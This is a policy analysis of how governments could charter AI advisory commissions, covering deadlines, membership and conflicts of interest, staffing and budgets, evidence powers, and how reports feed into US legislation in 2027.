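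Commissions often run late, so they need a rule for extensions. They have gotten more time in ways ranging from a new statute for the Hruska Commission to a change of bylaws for President Biden's Supreme Court commission. It is probably best to let the commissioners extend the final report's deadline once, by up to 60 days, if two-thirds agree and they publish the reason. Any longer extension should need the creator's approval. Good grounds would include late security clearances, a company's failure to supply evidence it had promised, or a major incident that bears directly on the mandate.

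A change in AI should not be enough to justify an extension, because AI will always be changing. The commissioners can cover ordinary changes in an update. They should have no power to extend the deadline for the first report, since a late answer to an urgent question may be worthless.

The charter should also leave time for comments on a draft of the final report. California allowed about three weeks and the White Commission about a month. There usually isn't time for this with the first report, but a few outside specialists can check its facts in a week. Once the first report is public, readers can point out errors before the commissioners write the final report.

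The table applies these rules to the example from the discussion of deadlines, in which Congress creates a commission on 1 March 2027 and its members first meet on 30 April.

| Stage | Date | Contents | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 29 July 2027 | Answer to the urgent question; list of evidence still missing | Majority for findings, two-thirds for recommendations |
| Public draft | 27 October 2027 | Proposed findings and advice, with 30 days for comments | Chair and vice chair |
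| Final report | 26 December 2027 | Answers to all three questions; decision on each early recommendation | Majority |
| Update | 26 June 2028 | Changed facts and the recommendations they affect | Majority |
| Termination | 31 July 2028 | None | None |

The commission would need only a few staff for the six months between the final report and the update. They could answer legislators' questions and track the facts most likely to change, such as what the newest models can do in safety tests. The update should not introduce new policies, because members would then need time to negotiate again.

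A commission that keeps issuing updates indefinitely becomes a permanent body. The Australian committee recommended a standing parliamentary committee on AI, which would be a sensible way to continue its work if the new committee had its own staff and a clear relationship with the existing ones. The National Security Commission's timeline also suggests that updates have limits. Another year of them would still have ended before ChatGPT's release, after which Congress would have needed to ask some quite different questions.

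## Choosing members and staff and giving them access to evidence

In the example above, the first report is due 90 days after the commissioners first meet. They could easily spend most of that time hiring staff and waiting for AI companies to answer letters, so a charter's rules for choosing people and getting evidence affect the schedule as much as its deadlines do.

### Members, parties and votes

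A large commission can include more of the groups its advice would affect, and Straus thinks this may help its proposals pass. A small one costs less and can decide faster. The White Commission needed only five members to study the appeals courts. An AI commission needs more kinds of expertise, but nine to eleven members would probably be enough.

Congress can require the party leaders who choose a commission's members to consult other people first. For a commission on wartime contracting, they had to consult the heads of the relevant committees. The same rule would be an easy concession to the committee heads who are resisting a select committee on AI, although consulting more people may delay the appointments.

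Few statutes require an exactly even party split. Most divide the appointments between majority and minority leaders, and a few limit how many members can belong to one party. Such limits are hard to enforce because many experts have no party. The records of the 9/11 and financial crisis commissions suggest that an even split helps but is not enough, and it can also produce deadlock. An even split also doesn't guarantee a range of views on AI, since leaders of both parties could choose people who agree about regulation.

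Congress can require members to have particular expertise, but the requirement is hard to word, because overly precise wording excludes useful people and overly vague wording has no effect. When four leaders choose members separately, each can also assume that another will appoint the person who understands AI models. A charter could solve this by giving each leader a category to fill. One leader might have to choose someone who has trained or tested frontier models, and another someone who has run a regulator.

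Serving legislators can introduce a commission's proposals as bills and defend them, as the two subcommittee chairs on the Federal Courts Study Committee were well placed to do. But they are busy, and they may gain more from a public fight than from a compromise. A commission of about ten members that includes two to four legislators gets most of the benefit and leaves the members from outside the legislature with enough votes to matter.

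Most statutes don't specify how many members must approve the final report, so a simple majority is enough. A higher threshold forces the majority to bargain, but Straus warns that members may then agree only on general statements. For a final report on AI, a simple majority is probably better, as long as the commission publishes the vote on each recommendation and any dissents.

### The Economy of the Future Commission bill

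The U.S. Senate's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026), from the Democrat Mark Warner and the Republican Mike Rounds, would create a commission on how AI is changing work, education and taxes. Its main terms are:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Voting members | 10: three each chosen by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and two each by the minority leaders |
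| Serving legislators | Four of the ten, one chosen by each leader |
| Expertise of the other six | AI, education, workforce retraining or taxation |
| Nonvoting members | The deputy secretaries of education, labor, commerce and the Treasury |
| Co-chairs | One Democrat and one Republican; one senator and one House member |
| Setup | Appointments within 45 days of enactment, first meeting within 60 |
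| Reports | Interim report within 7 months of enactment, final report within 13 |
| Money | $5.25 million |
| Termination | 120 days after the final report |

In the bill's text, the four leaders choose all ten voting members themselves, although FedScoop described two rounds of appointments. Direct appointment makes the 45-day deadline more realistic. The nonvoting seats are also a good idea, because they let the departments supply information without controlling the result.

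Other clauses need work. Because the list of expertise uses "or", all six outsiders could be tax experts. The four leaders must choose the co-chairs jointly, but the bill sets no deadline for this. The commission can't hire staff or issue subpoenas without co-chairs, so one leader could hold up its work by refusing to agree.

If Congress passed the bill in 2027, Democratic leaders would choose six voting members and Republican leaders four, the same split as on the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The bill repeatedly calls for "consensus" recommendations but lets a simple majority of those present and voting approve them. Seven members make a quorum, and the bill counts the deputy secretaries as members. Read literally, these rules would let the majority party's six appointees and one deputy secretary do business without anyone chosen by the minority party. A drafter could fix this by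 requiring a quorum of seven voting members, including at least two chosen by each party.

The timetable is the most serious problem. The bill lists 14 subjects, from school curricula to robotics supply chains, and counts both report deadlines from enactment. If the commission first met 60 days after enactment and spent 90 days on drafting and review, it would have 17 or 18 days per subject. If setup took the six months that Straus considers possible, it would have about nine days per subject.

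The interim report must also estimate how AI will change employment in each of roughly 1,000 industries, five and ten years ahead. If setup took six months, the commissioners would have one month to produce those estimates. They must state their confidence in the estimates, and that confidence would often be low.

The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on 11 March 2026. The companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026), went to five committees in April. Neither seems to have advanced since, and both will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, which would be a good time to move the deadlines.

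### Members from AI companies

The people who know most about frontier AI often work for the companies that build it, or own shares in them. A government can make these experts full members of a commission, let them advise without a vote, or limit them to testifying as witnesses. It can also appoint them on condition that they disclose their interests and step aside from decisions that affect those interests.

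The AI for Good Global Commission made company executives full members. Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026) lists the commission's 44 founding members. Twenty-seven hold senior posts at companies or investment firms, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Eight are presidents or ministers, six come from international organizations, and one heads the mobile phone industry's trade association. Only two represent nonprofit groups, and none represents a university.

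More than 30 organizations objected within days. They wrote to the head of the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency that set up the commission, that AI governance "cannot be shaped solely by state and corporate perspectives" (ECNL, *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin*, 2026). They asked for independent members from civil society and academia, and for a regular way to contribute. They complained that international bodies too often invite such groups to comment only after setting the priorities. Sonia Livingstone, a child safety expert who signed the letter, told Stokel-Walker that groups working with vulnerable people are the quickest to hear from people AI has harmed (*Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026).

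The organizers argue that the commission needs companies to get anything done. Co-chair Paul Kagame, Rwanda's president, said that "neither public sector nor private sector alone would deliver what is expected," according to allAfrica's *Success of New Commission On AI Depends On Public, Private Cooperation* (2026). His co-chair, Marc Benioff of Salesforce, told Axios that the commission would bring together "the people who build AI, deploy it, shape policy, and represent communities". The commission also plans to add members, which could address part of the criticism.

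The organizers' case is fairly good for much of what this commission does. The commission can't make rules, and one of its main goals is to bring AI to places that lack it. Munga (2026), in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, points out that its company members could help finance infrastructure in Africa, where the yearly shortfall is at least $68 billion. She also cautions that the UN-backed broadband commission on which this one is modeled made more than 70 policy recommendations over 15 years but missed several of its own targets, including getting everyone online.

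The case is much weaker for another part of its work. According to the AI for Good Global Commission's *About the Commission* page, the commission will examine "the appropriate level and sources of intervention" for responsible AI development. That includes how strictly governments should regulate several of the members' own companies. People whose companies would have to follow a rule should be heard on it, but they should not make up most of the panel that advises on whether to adopt it.

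### Four ways to use company expertise

**Full membership** for company executives gives a commission people who can tell it at once that a proposal won't work. Companies may also be more willing to follow rules that their own executives helped write. The National Security Commission on AI had members from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and it produced detailed proposals that Congress used. But most of its advice concerned what the government should buy, build and fund. A commission on safety rules would ask executives to vote on limits to their own business.

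Giving one developer full membership can also make it harder to get evidence from the others. OpenAI, for example, would have good reason not to give its unpublished test results to a panel that included a Google executive.

**Nonvoting advice** avoids having executives vote on rules that would govern them. A commission could set up a technical panel of engineers from universities and several companies to answer questions and check drafts for mistakes. The engineers would still have influence, since whoever explains the technology also affects which policies seem practical. Under American law, a subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee is exempt from the usual rules on open meetings, so the charter should require the panel to publish its advice. It should also exclude the panel from members' negotiations.

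**Testimony only** is the most open arrangement, because company witnesses speak on the record and rivals and critics can answer them. But lawyers prepare the witnesses, and commissioners who don't understand the technology may not notice what a careful answer leaves out. This option works well only if the commission has its own technical staff to suggest questions.

**Disclosure with recusal** suits people with limited conflicts. A professor with a research grant from one company could disclose it and sit out any decision about that company. It doesn't suit a current employee of a frontier developer, because nearly every question before the commission would affect the employer, and the member would have to either sit out most of the work or ignore the rule. Disclosure can also deter people, as it did when Henry Kissinger gave up the chair of the 9/11 Commission.

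The Warner and Rounds bill is stricter, barring leaders from appointing anyone with "any personal or financial interest" in the commission's duties. Those duties cover taxes, schools, energy and manufacturing, so a literal reading would exclude almost everybody. The bill doesn't define an interest, require anyone to disclose one or name an official to enforce the ban, so in practice each leader would decide what the ban meant. The ban is also hard to reconcile with the sponsors' promise, in *Warner, Rounds Unveil Bipartisan Plan to Prepare American Workers* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), to bring in experts "from across industries".

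A better rule would set each person's role by the size of their stake. Current employees of frontier developers, and people with large investments in them, could testify or join a nonvoting panel. Former employees could be full members if they had sold their shares and published a list of their recent clients and employers. People who can't sell their shares in a private company could advise without a vote. South Australia appointed a commissioner who had worked with OpenAI. A published statement of that work, with rules on when she should step aside, would let the public judge whether the work mattered.

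This rule would exclude some of the best-informed candidates. The loss would be limited, because people change jobs often in this field and many experts now work at universities, testing organizations or government institutes. These experts have biases too. Someone who has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence has no money at stake but may find it just as hard to change position. Appointing people with different views is a better way to handle strong opinions than excluding everyone who holds them, which would leave mainly people who haven't thought much about AI.

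### Staff and money

In 2019 the Congressional Research Service found spending records for 20 of the 153 congressional commissions created since 1989. Their total spending ranged from $286,851, for a commission on war claims in Guam, to almost $13.9 million. These 20 may not be typical, but a drafter can use them as a starting point for estimating a budget.

| Commission | Fiscal years | Total spent | Staff | Consultants | Travel |
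|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of Higher Education | 1997–98 | $0.7 million | 58% | 33% | 8% |
| Antitrust Modernization | 2004–07 | $4.4 million | 52% | 4% | 6% |
| Gambling Impact Study | 1997–99 | $5.0 million | 31% | 46% | 4% |
| Future of the Army | 2015–16 | $6.5 million | 57% | 15% | 7% |
| Veterans' Disability Benefits | 2005–08 | $13.9 million | 16% | 22% | 3% |

Congress allowed the National Security Commission on AI up to $10 million from the Pentagon's budget. The Warner and Rounds bill has $5.25 million, about half as much. Assuming each staff member costs $200,000 a year including benefits, half the money in the bill would pay for about nine people until the commission closed. The 9/11 Commission had a staff of nearly 80. Nine people could handle three questions, but they could not cover 14 subjects and also produce a forecast for every industry.

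Most statutes that create commissions don't fund them directly. About two in five authorize funding that Congress must then appropriate in a separate act, which it may never do. Another quarter let the commission draw on money Congress has appropriated for something else, usually an agency's budget. The Warner and Rounds bill provides the money directly, and other drafters should copy that clause.

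The executive director is the most urgent hire. The whole commission usually chooses the director, though some statutes leave the choice to the chairs. The financial crisis commission lost months to a late start and then replaced its director halfway through. A government could reduce the risk of delay by naming the chair in advance, so that the chair is ready to propose a director at the first meeting. The director probably needs experience of running an inquiry on a deadline more than knowledge of AI, which other staff can supply.

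Pay is the main obstacle to hiring those other staff. In 2022, the most common pay limit for commission employees was $163,500 a year. Frontier AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. Some researchers would take a large pay cut for a year of public service, but if a commission needs a few such people, its charter should allow higher pay for two or three technical posts. Raising the limit for everyone would use up the budget.

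Commissions can also borrow officials. The Warner and Rounds bill lets agencies lend staff without charge, though Straus notes that agencies may lend more willingly if the commission pays. Borrowed officials often already have security clearances, so they can read classified files while new employees wait for theirs. But they will return to their agencies, so they should not lead the work on those agencies' mistakes.

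The bill would let the commission accept donated services and property from private organizations, but not money. An AI company barred from having an employee on the commission could therefore still lend it engineers or computing power. The bill also exempts the commission from the laws on open meetings and public records, so the public might not find out. A charter should ban such gifts from companies that the report could affect and require the commission to publicly disclose all others.

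### Getting information from agencies

Most American commissions can ask federal agencies for information but have little recourse if an agency refuses. Congress has sometimes added pressure short of a subpoena. The Commission on Wartime Contracting had to notify the relevant congressional committees when it couldn't get documents or testimony. A commission on veterans' treatment had to report every 30 days on how well the Department of Veterans Affairs was cooperating.

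Both methods would suit a commission on AI. An agency head who ignores a commission's letter may answer once an oversight committee knows the request went unanswered, particularly when the other party controls the committee. The monthly report could also list requests that AI companies refused.

### Subpoenas

The National Security Commission on AI isn't among the 12 congressional commissions that Straus lists as having subpoena power. It mainly needed information from agencies that wanted to help. An inquiry into unreported incidents at frontier companies would more often need documents that those companies would prefer to keep private.

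The rule for approving subpoenas determines whether a commission can use its subpoena power. The Warner and Rounds bill requires both co-chairs, who come from different parties, to sign each subpoena, so either could block it. The 9/11 and financial crisis commissions could also issue subpoenas by a vote of their members. An AI commission should have the same option, with the vote requiring support from at least one appointee of each party. That would prevent one party from issuing subpoenas alone for partisan ends, without giving any one person a veto.

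A subpoena doesn't guarantee a quick answer. Under the bill, anyone who refuses to comply could be prosecuted under the law on contempt of Congress, but prosecutors in the executive branch would have to bring the case, and it could easily outlast the commission. The power is still valuable because most companies would rather negotiate than publicly defy a legal order. Some prefer a subpoena because it protects them from complaints that they gave away confidential information.

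National borders also limit the power to compel evidence. South Australia's commissioners have this power, but the records they would most want from OpenAI or Anthropic are probably in the United States. To get them, the commissioners may have to rely on the companies' local offices, or on the companies' wish to keep doing business with Australian governments.

A good demand for evidence is also specific. Goldman Sachs gave the financial crisis commission several billion pages, and an AI developer could do the same with the logs of a single large experiment if asked for "all documents about safety." A commission could instead request every case in a six-month period when a model got past its restrictions, with the date when managers learned of each. The developer would find it harder to hide the relevant evidence among other documents, and the commission could check the answer more easily.

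### Classified material and trade secrets

Some evidence on AI is classified, and some is kept secret because it is commercially valuable. Congress set a workable model for handling classified evidence when it told a commission on the intelligence agencies to publish as much of its report as possible and send the rest to the president and the intelligence committees in a separate annex. An AI commission could publish a finding that models can help people carry out cyberattacks and put the working attack methods in the annex.

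Security clearances take longer to arrange, as the 9/11 Commission found. A charter can require agencies to start the checks on the day they receive a name and to report any case that takes more than 60 days. Meanwhile, commissioners can begin with the unclassified questions. Choosing only people who already have clearances would be a mistake, because most of them come from defense and intelligence and may see AI mainly as a security matter.

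The Warner and Rounds bill has rules for classified information but none for trade secrets. It exempts all of the commission's records from the public records law. This would reassure companies that competitors couldn't request their files, but the exemption also covers records that contain nothing secret.

A narrower arrangement would protect companies nearly as well. Staff could read the most sensitive documents at the company's office and take notes but no copies. The charter could bar members and staff from disclosing trade secrets and from working for a competitor for a year after their service. The company could mark what it considers secret, but the commission should make the final decision, because otherwise companies could label embarrassing incident reports as trade secrets. The charter should also set a date for releasing the remaining records, since releasing records made the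 financial crisis commission's work very useful to researchers.

### Government testing bodies

A British commission that wanted a model tested could ask the AI Security Institute, which publishes results of its own tests. An American commission would have a weaker partner in the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

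Besides its money problems, the center has had trouble keeping a leader. One director lasted days and the next a few months, and by November it had no permanent head. It has also stopped publishing its findings on particular models. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the center more influence and money, but critics fear that officials could soften its findings to please the industry. A commission that relied on the center should ask for the original data as well as the conclusions. The commission's charter could give the center extra money for this work and protect its right to answer the commission directly.

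Private testing organizations are an alternative, but AI developers can restrict their access or stop using them. A commission could hire one itself and ask each developer for the same access on the same terms. It should also ask for the complete record of what a model did during a test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gives the example of an AI agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake along the way. A tester who checked only the final booking would miss the mistake.

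American commissioners can also read the British results, which are a good source on what models can do but can't show how an American company handled a particular incident.

### Working without compulsory powers

A commission that can't compel anyone to give evidence can still learn a great deal. Companies publish safety policies and test results. Researchers can test any public model and, without asking permission, closely examine models with downloadable weights. Hospitals, banks and government departments know how often the systems they buy go wrong. Former employees can describe how a company makes decisions, though the commission would need to protect them from retaliation and check their accounts against other evidence.

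Commissioners can also use competition between developers by sending them all the same 20 questions and publishing a table of who answered. A company that refuses will then have to explain why its rivals could reply. This approach probably works better for questions about procedures, such as who can stop a training run, than for questions whose answers could lead to a lawsuit.

The biggest gap in the evidence would be information that only the companies have. Outsiders can't test a model that a company hasn't released or count incidents it hasn't reported. A commission without subpoena power should state this limit in its findings, because "We found no evidence of other intrusions" means little if no company was required to hand over its logs.

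### How delays use up the deadline

The commission in the earlier example had about 120 days for research. Suppose its staff send a company their questions on the first day and allow 30 days for a reply. The company asks for 30 more and then sends an incomplete answer, so half the time is gone. If the members take two weeks to approve a subpoena and give the company another 30 days to comply, the commission has 16 days left to read what arrives.

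The delay in this example comes from ordinary conduct, and a charter can prevent some of it by ordering agencies to deliver a standard set of records before the first meeting, including every AI incident reported to them in the past two years. It can require anyone who receives a request to preserve the relevant documents, since companies may routinely delete logs. It can also allow one extension of 15 days, after which the members must vote on a subpoena at their next meeting. With those rules and the same 30 days to comply, the documents would arrive after about 80 days instead of 104, leaving 40 days to study them.

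## Getting from the report to a decision

Commissioners can't control what happens to their advice after they submit it. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress usually has no duty even to reply to a commission. If a report goes only to the president, legislators may be less likely to act on it. A charter's drafters can't make a later legislature agree with the commissioners, but they can decide when the report is due and who must respond to it, and they can pay someone to track what happens to it.

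### Timing and draft bills

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission reported in March 2020, less than four months before the House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the annual defense bill. The commission followed up with more than 50 proposals written as legislation, so congressional staff could edit a text instead of drafting one. Congress put about 25 of the recommendations into that year's bill, including one to create a national cyber director in the White House. Having four serving members of Congress as commissioners helped.

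A charter can require both a reporting date and draft legislation. The date is probably more important. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission could not have influenced the main financial reform, even with draft text, because Congress passed it before the commission reported. Draft text saves time for a proposal that already has supporters, but it doesn't win new ones. Congress did not enact the statute the White Commission drafted for the Ninth Circuit.

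The start of a new legislature can also be a good time to act on a report. In January 2007, Democrats had just taken both houses of Congress under a Republican president, much as they will in January 2027. The first bill they brought to the House floor carried out many of the 9/11 Commission's remaining recommendations, and President Bush signed the final version that August. By then the report was more than two years old, but appointees of both parties had signed it, and no American report on AI has the same standing today.

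### Duties to respond

The Federal Advisory Committee Act already requires the president to respond to public reports from presidential advisory committees. The president or a delegate has one year to tell Congress what the administration proposes to do about the report, or why it will do nothing. A year is far too long for AI. The requirement also doesn't cover a group made up entirely of federal officials, though it could cover the science advisers' report on AI risk if they publish it and address it to the president.

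Australia has a shorter deadline. By long-standing practice, the federal government should respond to a Senate committee's report within three months, but it doesn't always do so. It took 16 months to respond to the committee on adopting AI, and the ministers responsible faced no consequences.

Australia's royal commission on child sexual abuse in institutions had better results. In December 2017 it asked the federal and state governments to respond within six months and then to report on their progress every year for five years. The federal government responded in June 2018, and annual reports followed. The commissioners could not enforce this timetable, but the public had enormous sympathy for the survivors, and an AI commission may not be able to count on similar support.

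A government can also meet a deadline without committing to much. In November 2023, Australia's government accepted, or accepted "in principle", all 56 recommendations it counted in the Robodebt report. Acceptance "in principle" can mean anything from full agreement to effective rejection. A charter should therefore require the government to say, within about 90 days, whether it will carry out each recommendation, which official is responsible and when the work will be finished. The government should also give reasons for any recommendation it rejects.

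The Super Intelligence Force is different because the president's own officials are writing its report, so requiring the White House to respond would add little. A requirement to publish the report would be more useful to Congress. A committee could also invite the Force's chair, Jay Clayton, to explain the report at a hearing in March, which would need no new law.

### Guaranteed votes

Some American charters have gone further and guaranteed that Congress would vote on the commission's proposals. The best-known recent attempt began in August 2011, when Congress told a joint committee of 12 legislators, six from each party, to write a bill reducing federal deficits by $1.5 trillion over ten years. If seven members approved the bill by 23 November, both houses had to vote on it by 23 December, without amendments. If the effort failed, large automatic spending cuts would follow. The members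 announced on 21 November that they could not agree, so no vote took place.

That committee had draft legislation, a deadline, a guaranteed vote and a heavy penalty for failure, but its members still didn't reach a compromise on taxes and health spending. A guaranteed vote may even make agreement harder, because members know that whatever they sign could soon become law.

Legislators are also reluctant to give up control of their agenda. In January 2010, the Senate voted 53–46 for a debt commission whose proposals would be guaranteed a vote, but the measure needed 60 votes to pass. President Obama then created a weaker version by executive order.

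### The base closure commissions

The military base closure commissions' lists took effect unless Congress stopped them, which is stronger than a guaranteed vote. By the 1980s, the Pentagon had more bases than it needed, but a 1977 law had made closures so slow that large ones had practically ended. Congress got around its own law by handing the choice to temporary commissions in 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005.

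In the usual version, the defense secretary proposed closures, the commissioners reviewed them, and the president accepted or rejected the resulting list. Once the president sent an accepted list to Congress, legislators had 45 days, not counting long recesses, to reject all of it. They could not remove a single base. According to the Congressional Research Service's *“Fast Track” Legislative Procedures Governing Congressional Consideration of a Defense Base Closure* (2015), the rules also prevented opponents of a list from being stalled:

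- The armed services committees had 20 days to act on a resolution rejecting the list, after which it went to the full house automatically.
- Any member could then call for a vote.
- Debate lasted no more than two hours, with no amendments.

Rejecting a list was still very hard. The president had just approved it and would probably veto the resolution, so opponents would need two-thirds of both houses. They never came close to a simple majority. The House rejected the first such resolution by 381 votes to 43, and the one with the most support lost by 324 votes to 85, in 2005. Members with a threatened base could vote against the list and tell their constituents they had fought for the base, while the list still took effect.

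The five rounds covered the closure or reorganization of 424 bases or parts of bases. The Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025) puts their total cost through fiscal year 2020 at $64.5 billion, about 50 percent above the commissions' first estimates, partly because of environmental cleanup. The Pentagon says the rounds save $12 billion a year, but congressional auditors doubt that this figure is still accurate.

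GAO's *Military Bases* (2018) found that the Pentagon generally had not measured whether the 2005 round of base closures met its goals, such as reducing excess property. GAO had already asked the Pentagon to plan such measurements for any future round, and the Pentagon refused. A commission on AI could avoid this gap by stating, for each recommendation, what result would show that it had worked.

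Congress eventually became unwilling to use the method again. The Pentagon asked for another round in every budget request for fiscal years 2013 to 2018, and Congress refused each time.

### Why AI policy doesn't fit the base closure model

A base closure list contains many decisions of one kind. The government owns the bases and can compare them using the same data, and the defense secretary can close them without further legislation. A commission's advice on AI would mostly be about what private companies must do. Acting on it would require defining which companies the rules cover, setting the penalties and choosing a regulator, which in the United States usually takes a statute.

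If a commission's AI rules took effect unless Congress voted them down, the commissioners would come close to writing the law. Companies would almost certainly challenge this in court. The base closure laws mostly avoided this problem because they gave the executive branch a limited power over the government's own property.

The all-or-nothing vote would also work differently for AI. It protected base closures because each member of Congress objected to only one or two and had no reason to help colleagues save their bases. A package that combined licensing, copyright and liability rules for AI companies could unite the opponents of all three. The president has to approve the list before it goes to Congress, and Donald Trump, who prefers voluntary measures, could decline to send a list of new AI rules.

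Even the special voting rules are weaker than they look, because each house can change its procedures at any time. The House twice set aside the statute's rules for the 1989 resolution, and in 2005 it decided that only the majority leader or someone he chose could call for the vote. A guarantee of a vote on AI would therefore hold only as long as the majority supported it.

The model could still suit a few narrow questions about the government's own activities. Congress might ask a commission to list the overlapping AI reporting duties that federal agencies should merge, or the federal laboratories that should test dangerous models, and let the list take effect unless Congress rejected it. For rules on companies, a more realistic charter would provide for a committee hearing and a vote on whether to take up the commission's bill, with amendments allowed.

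### What British inquiries show about follow-up

Britain has often held public inquiries without checking fully whether the government acted on their advice. In 2017, the Institute for Government, a London think tank, studied 68 public inquiries held since 1990. Parliamentary select committees had fully followed up only six of them to see what the government had done.

This figure shows how rarely Parliament checked. A department may carry out a recommendation without anyone checking, but then the public can't tell whether officials completed it or dropped it.

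A House of Lords committee returned to the problem in September 2024, in *Public inquiries: Enhancing public trust*. It was reviewing how the Inquiries Act 2005 worked, so it relied mainly on testimony and existing research and did not repeat the think tank's count. It concluded that governments too often accepted recommendations and then failed to carry them out, which made similar disasters more likely. It wanted a permanent committee of both houses to monitor how governments acted on recommendations.

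The government replied in February 2025 that a new committee was a matter for Parliament. Later that month, in its response to the inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, it promised to publish a record of the recommendations that inquiries had made since 2024 and what it was doing about each. Such a record makes it much easier to check what the government has done, but departments still report on themselves. The Lords' proposal would have let politicians outside the government question those departments.

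### Paying for follow-up

The British inquiry into how the health service gave patients infected blood did its own follow-up. Sir Brian Langstaff, who led it, published his main report in May 2024 but did not close the inquiry, so he still had the staff and legal powers to hold new hearings a year later on delays in compensation. He published a further report in July 2025, and ministers soon agreed to change parts of the compensation scheme.

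The 9/11 Commission closed a month after it reported, so its members raised private money and continued as a nonprofit group. In December 2005 they published a report card that gave the government five Fs, 12 Ds and one A-minus. It attracted much press coverage and may have helped keep attention on the unfinished recommendations until Congress took them up in 2007. The National Security Commission on AI had seven months for official follow-up after it reported, and its chair then founded a private successor.

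Official follow-up is cheap compared with the inquiry. If an employee costs $200,000 a year, employing three people for seven months after the final report would cost about $350,000. They could publish the government's answer to each recommendation and brief the legislators drafting bills. Congress should provide this money at the start, since it may have lost interest by the time the report arrives.

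Commissioners who monitor their own advice have a reason to be generous in counting recommendations as implemented, as critics could say of the Solarium Commission's successor. It would be better for the remaining staff to collect the facts and for auditors or a legislative committee to assess them.

### What Congress will decide before the Force reports

If the Super Intelligence Force's 120 days began when it adopted its charter, as Gold reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026), its report is due on 12 February 2027. Congress may settle several AI questions before then.

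The controls on selling AI chips to China matter most. Three bills that would tighten them have won the approval they needed to join the annual defense bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The defense bill still has to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. Senate leaders hope to vote on it in the week before government funding runs out on 11 December (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*).

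Congress has also finished a bill to speed up environmental permits, which affect how quickly companies can build data centers and the power plants that supply them. The House passed it on 1 December and sent it to the president (Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026)).

The next Congress meets on 3 January. The House usually adopts its rules that day and can use them to create select committees, as K&L Gates' *New Majorities, New Gavels* (2026) explains. The House could therefore decide whether to create an AI committee 40 days before the Force reports. The president's budget request is due by law on 1 February, though presidents often send it late. If the Force wants new money for testing AI models, it will probably have to ask Congress to add it.

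### Bills that could use the Force's report

The leading federal bill on AI safety is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026. It would require developers of frontier models to report incidents and submit to independent audits. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". The Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only state laws that are less strict, a change Obernolte has not yet accepted, according to Lau and colleagues.

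The bill will expire with the current Congress, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. They have time to use the Force's report. House Democrats' announced priorities for their first 100 days, which end on 12 April, include a ban on stock trading by members of Congress and the restoration of food aid, but not AI (IBTimes UK's *Jeffries Sets Out Democrats' First Priorities as They Prepare to Take Control*). Legislators also have not yet agreed on what a final AI bill should include or whether federal law should override state rules, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

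The president is a bigger obstacle than the calendar. In October, Trump said of a Democratic Congress, "I veto everything" (The Rio Times' *What a New Congress Changes for Your Bills*). Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, they would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to override a veto. They would also need four Senate Republicans to end debate, which normally takes 60 votes.

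The Force's report may therefore matter most to Republicans. If Trump's own officials recommended mandatory incident reporting, a Republican could vote for it without seeming to oppose the president. If they said the voluntary system was enough, the same Republican would have a good excuse to vote no.

AI measures are more likely to become law inside a bill that Congress has to pass. One possibility is a funding bill in the spring, since negotiators are discussing a temporary measure that would last until late March (The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*). Another is the next defense bill. The defense bill for the 2021 fiscal year included some of the National Security Commission on AI's proposals and became law after Congress overrode Trump's veto. But measures can still be removed before such a bill passes, as happened in 2025, when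 Nvidia and the White House got a similar chip measure taken out of the defense bill.

### Which reports would arrive in time

The defense bill's progress in 2026 gives a rough timetable for 2027. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June (MeriTalk, *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*), and the full House passed it on 22 July (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). Progress in the Senate stalled in July, and leaders were still negotiating in early December. Democratic leaders may choose different dates, but a proposal that arrives by April should be early enough for the committee's draft. One that arrives after July would need a sponsor in the Senate or in the final negotiations.

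The table applies this timetable to reports already due and to commissions Congress might create. For the new commissions, it assumes the law takes effect on 1 March 2027, which would be very fast.

| Report | Date due | What it could inform in 2027 | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's AI steering committee | 31 January 2027 | Defense bill, from the first draft | Chip controls in the current defense bill |
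| Super Intelligence Force | 12 February 2027 | AI safety bills, a spring funding bill, the defense bill | Chip controls, permitting bill, House rules |
| Three-question commission, first report | 29 July 2027 | Senate debate and final talks on the defense bill; other AI bills still pending | House version of the defense bill |
| Baird's commission, if its six months run from enactment | 1 September 2027 | Final talks on defense and spending bills | Committee drafts of both |
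| Economy of the Future Commission, interim report | 1 October 2027 | Possibly the final talks | Most of the year's bills |
| Three-question commission, final report | 26 December 2027 | Nothing | The whole 2027 session |
| Economy of the Future Commission, final report | 1 April 2028 | Nothing | The whole 2027 session |

Only the two groups of officials are likely to report early enough to shape the main bills from the start. Neither group is independent, so committees that want other views will have to hold their own hearings. A new commission could still be useful in 2028, when its final report might inform another defense bill before the presidential election.

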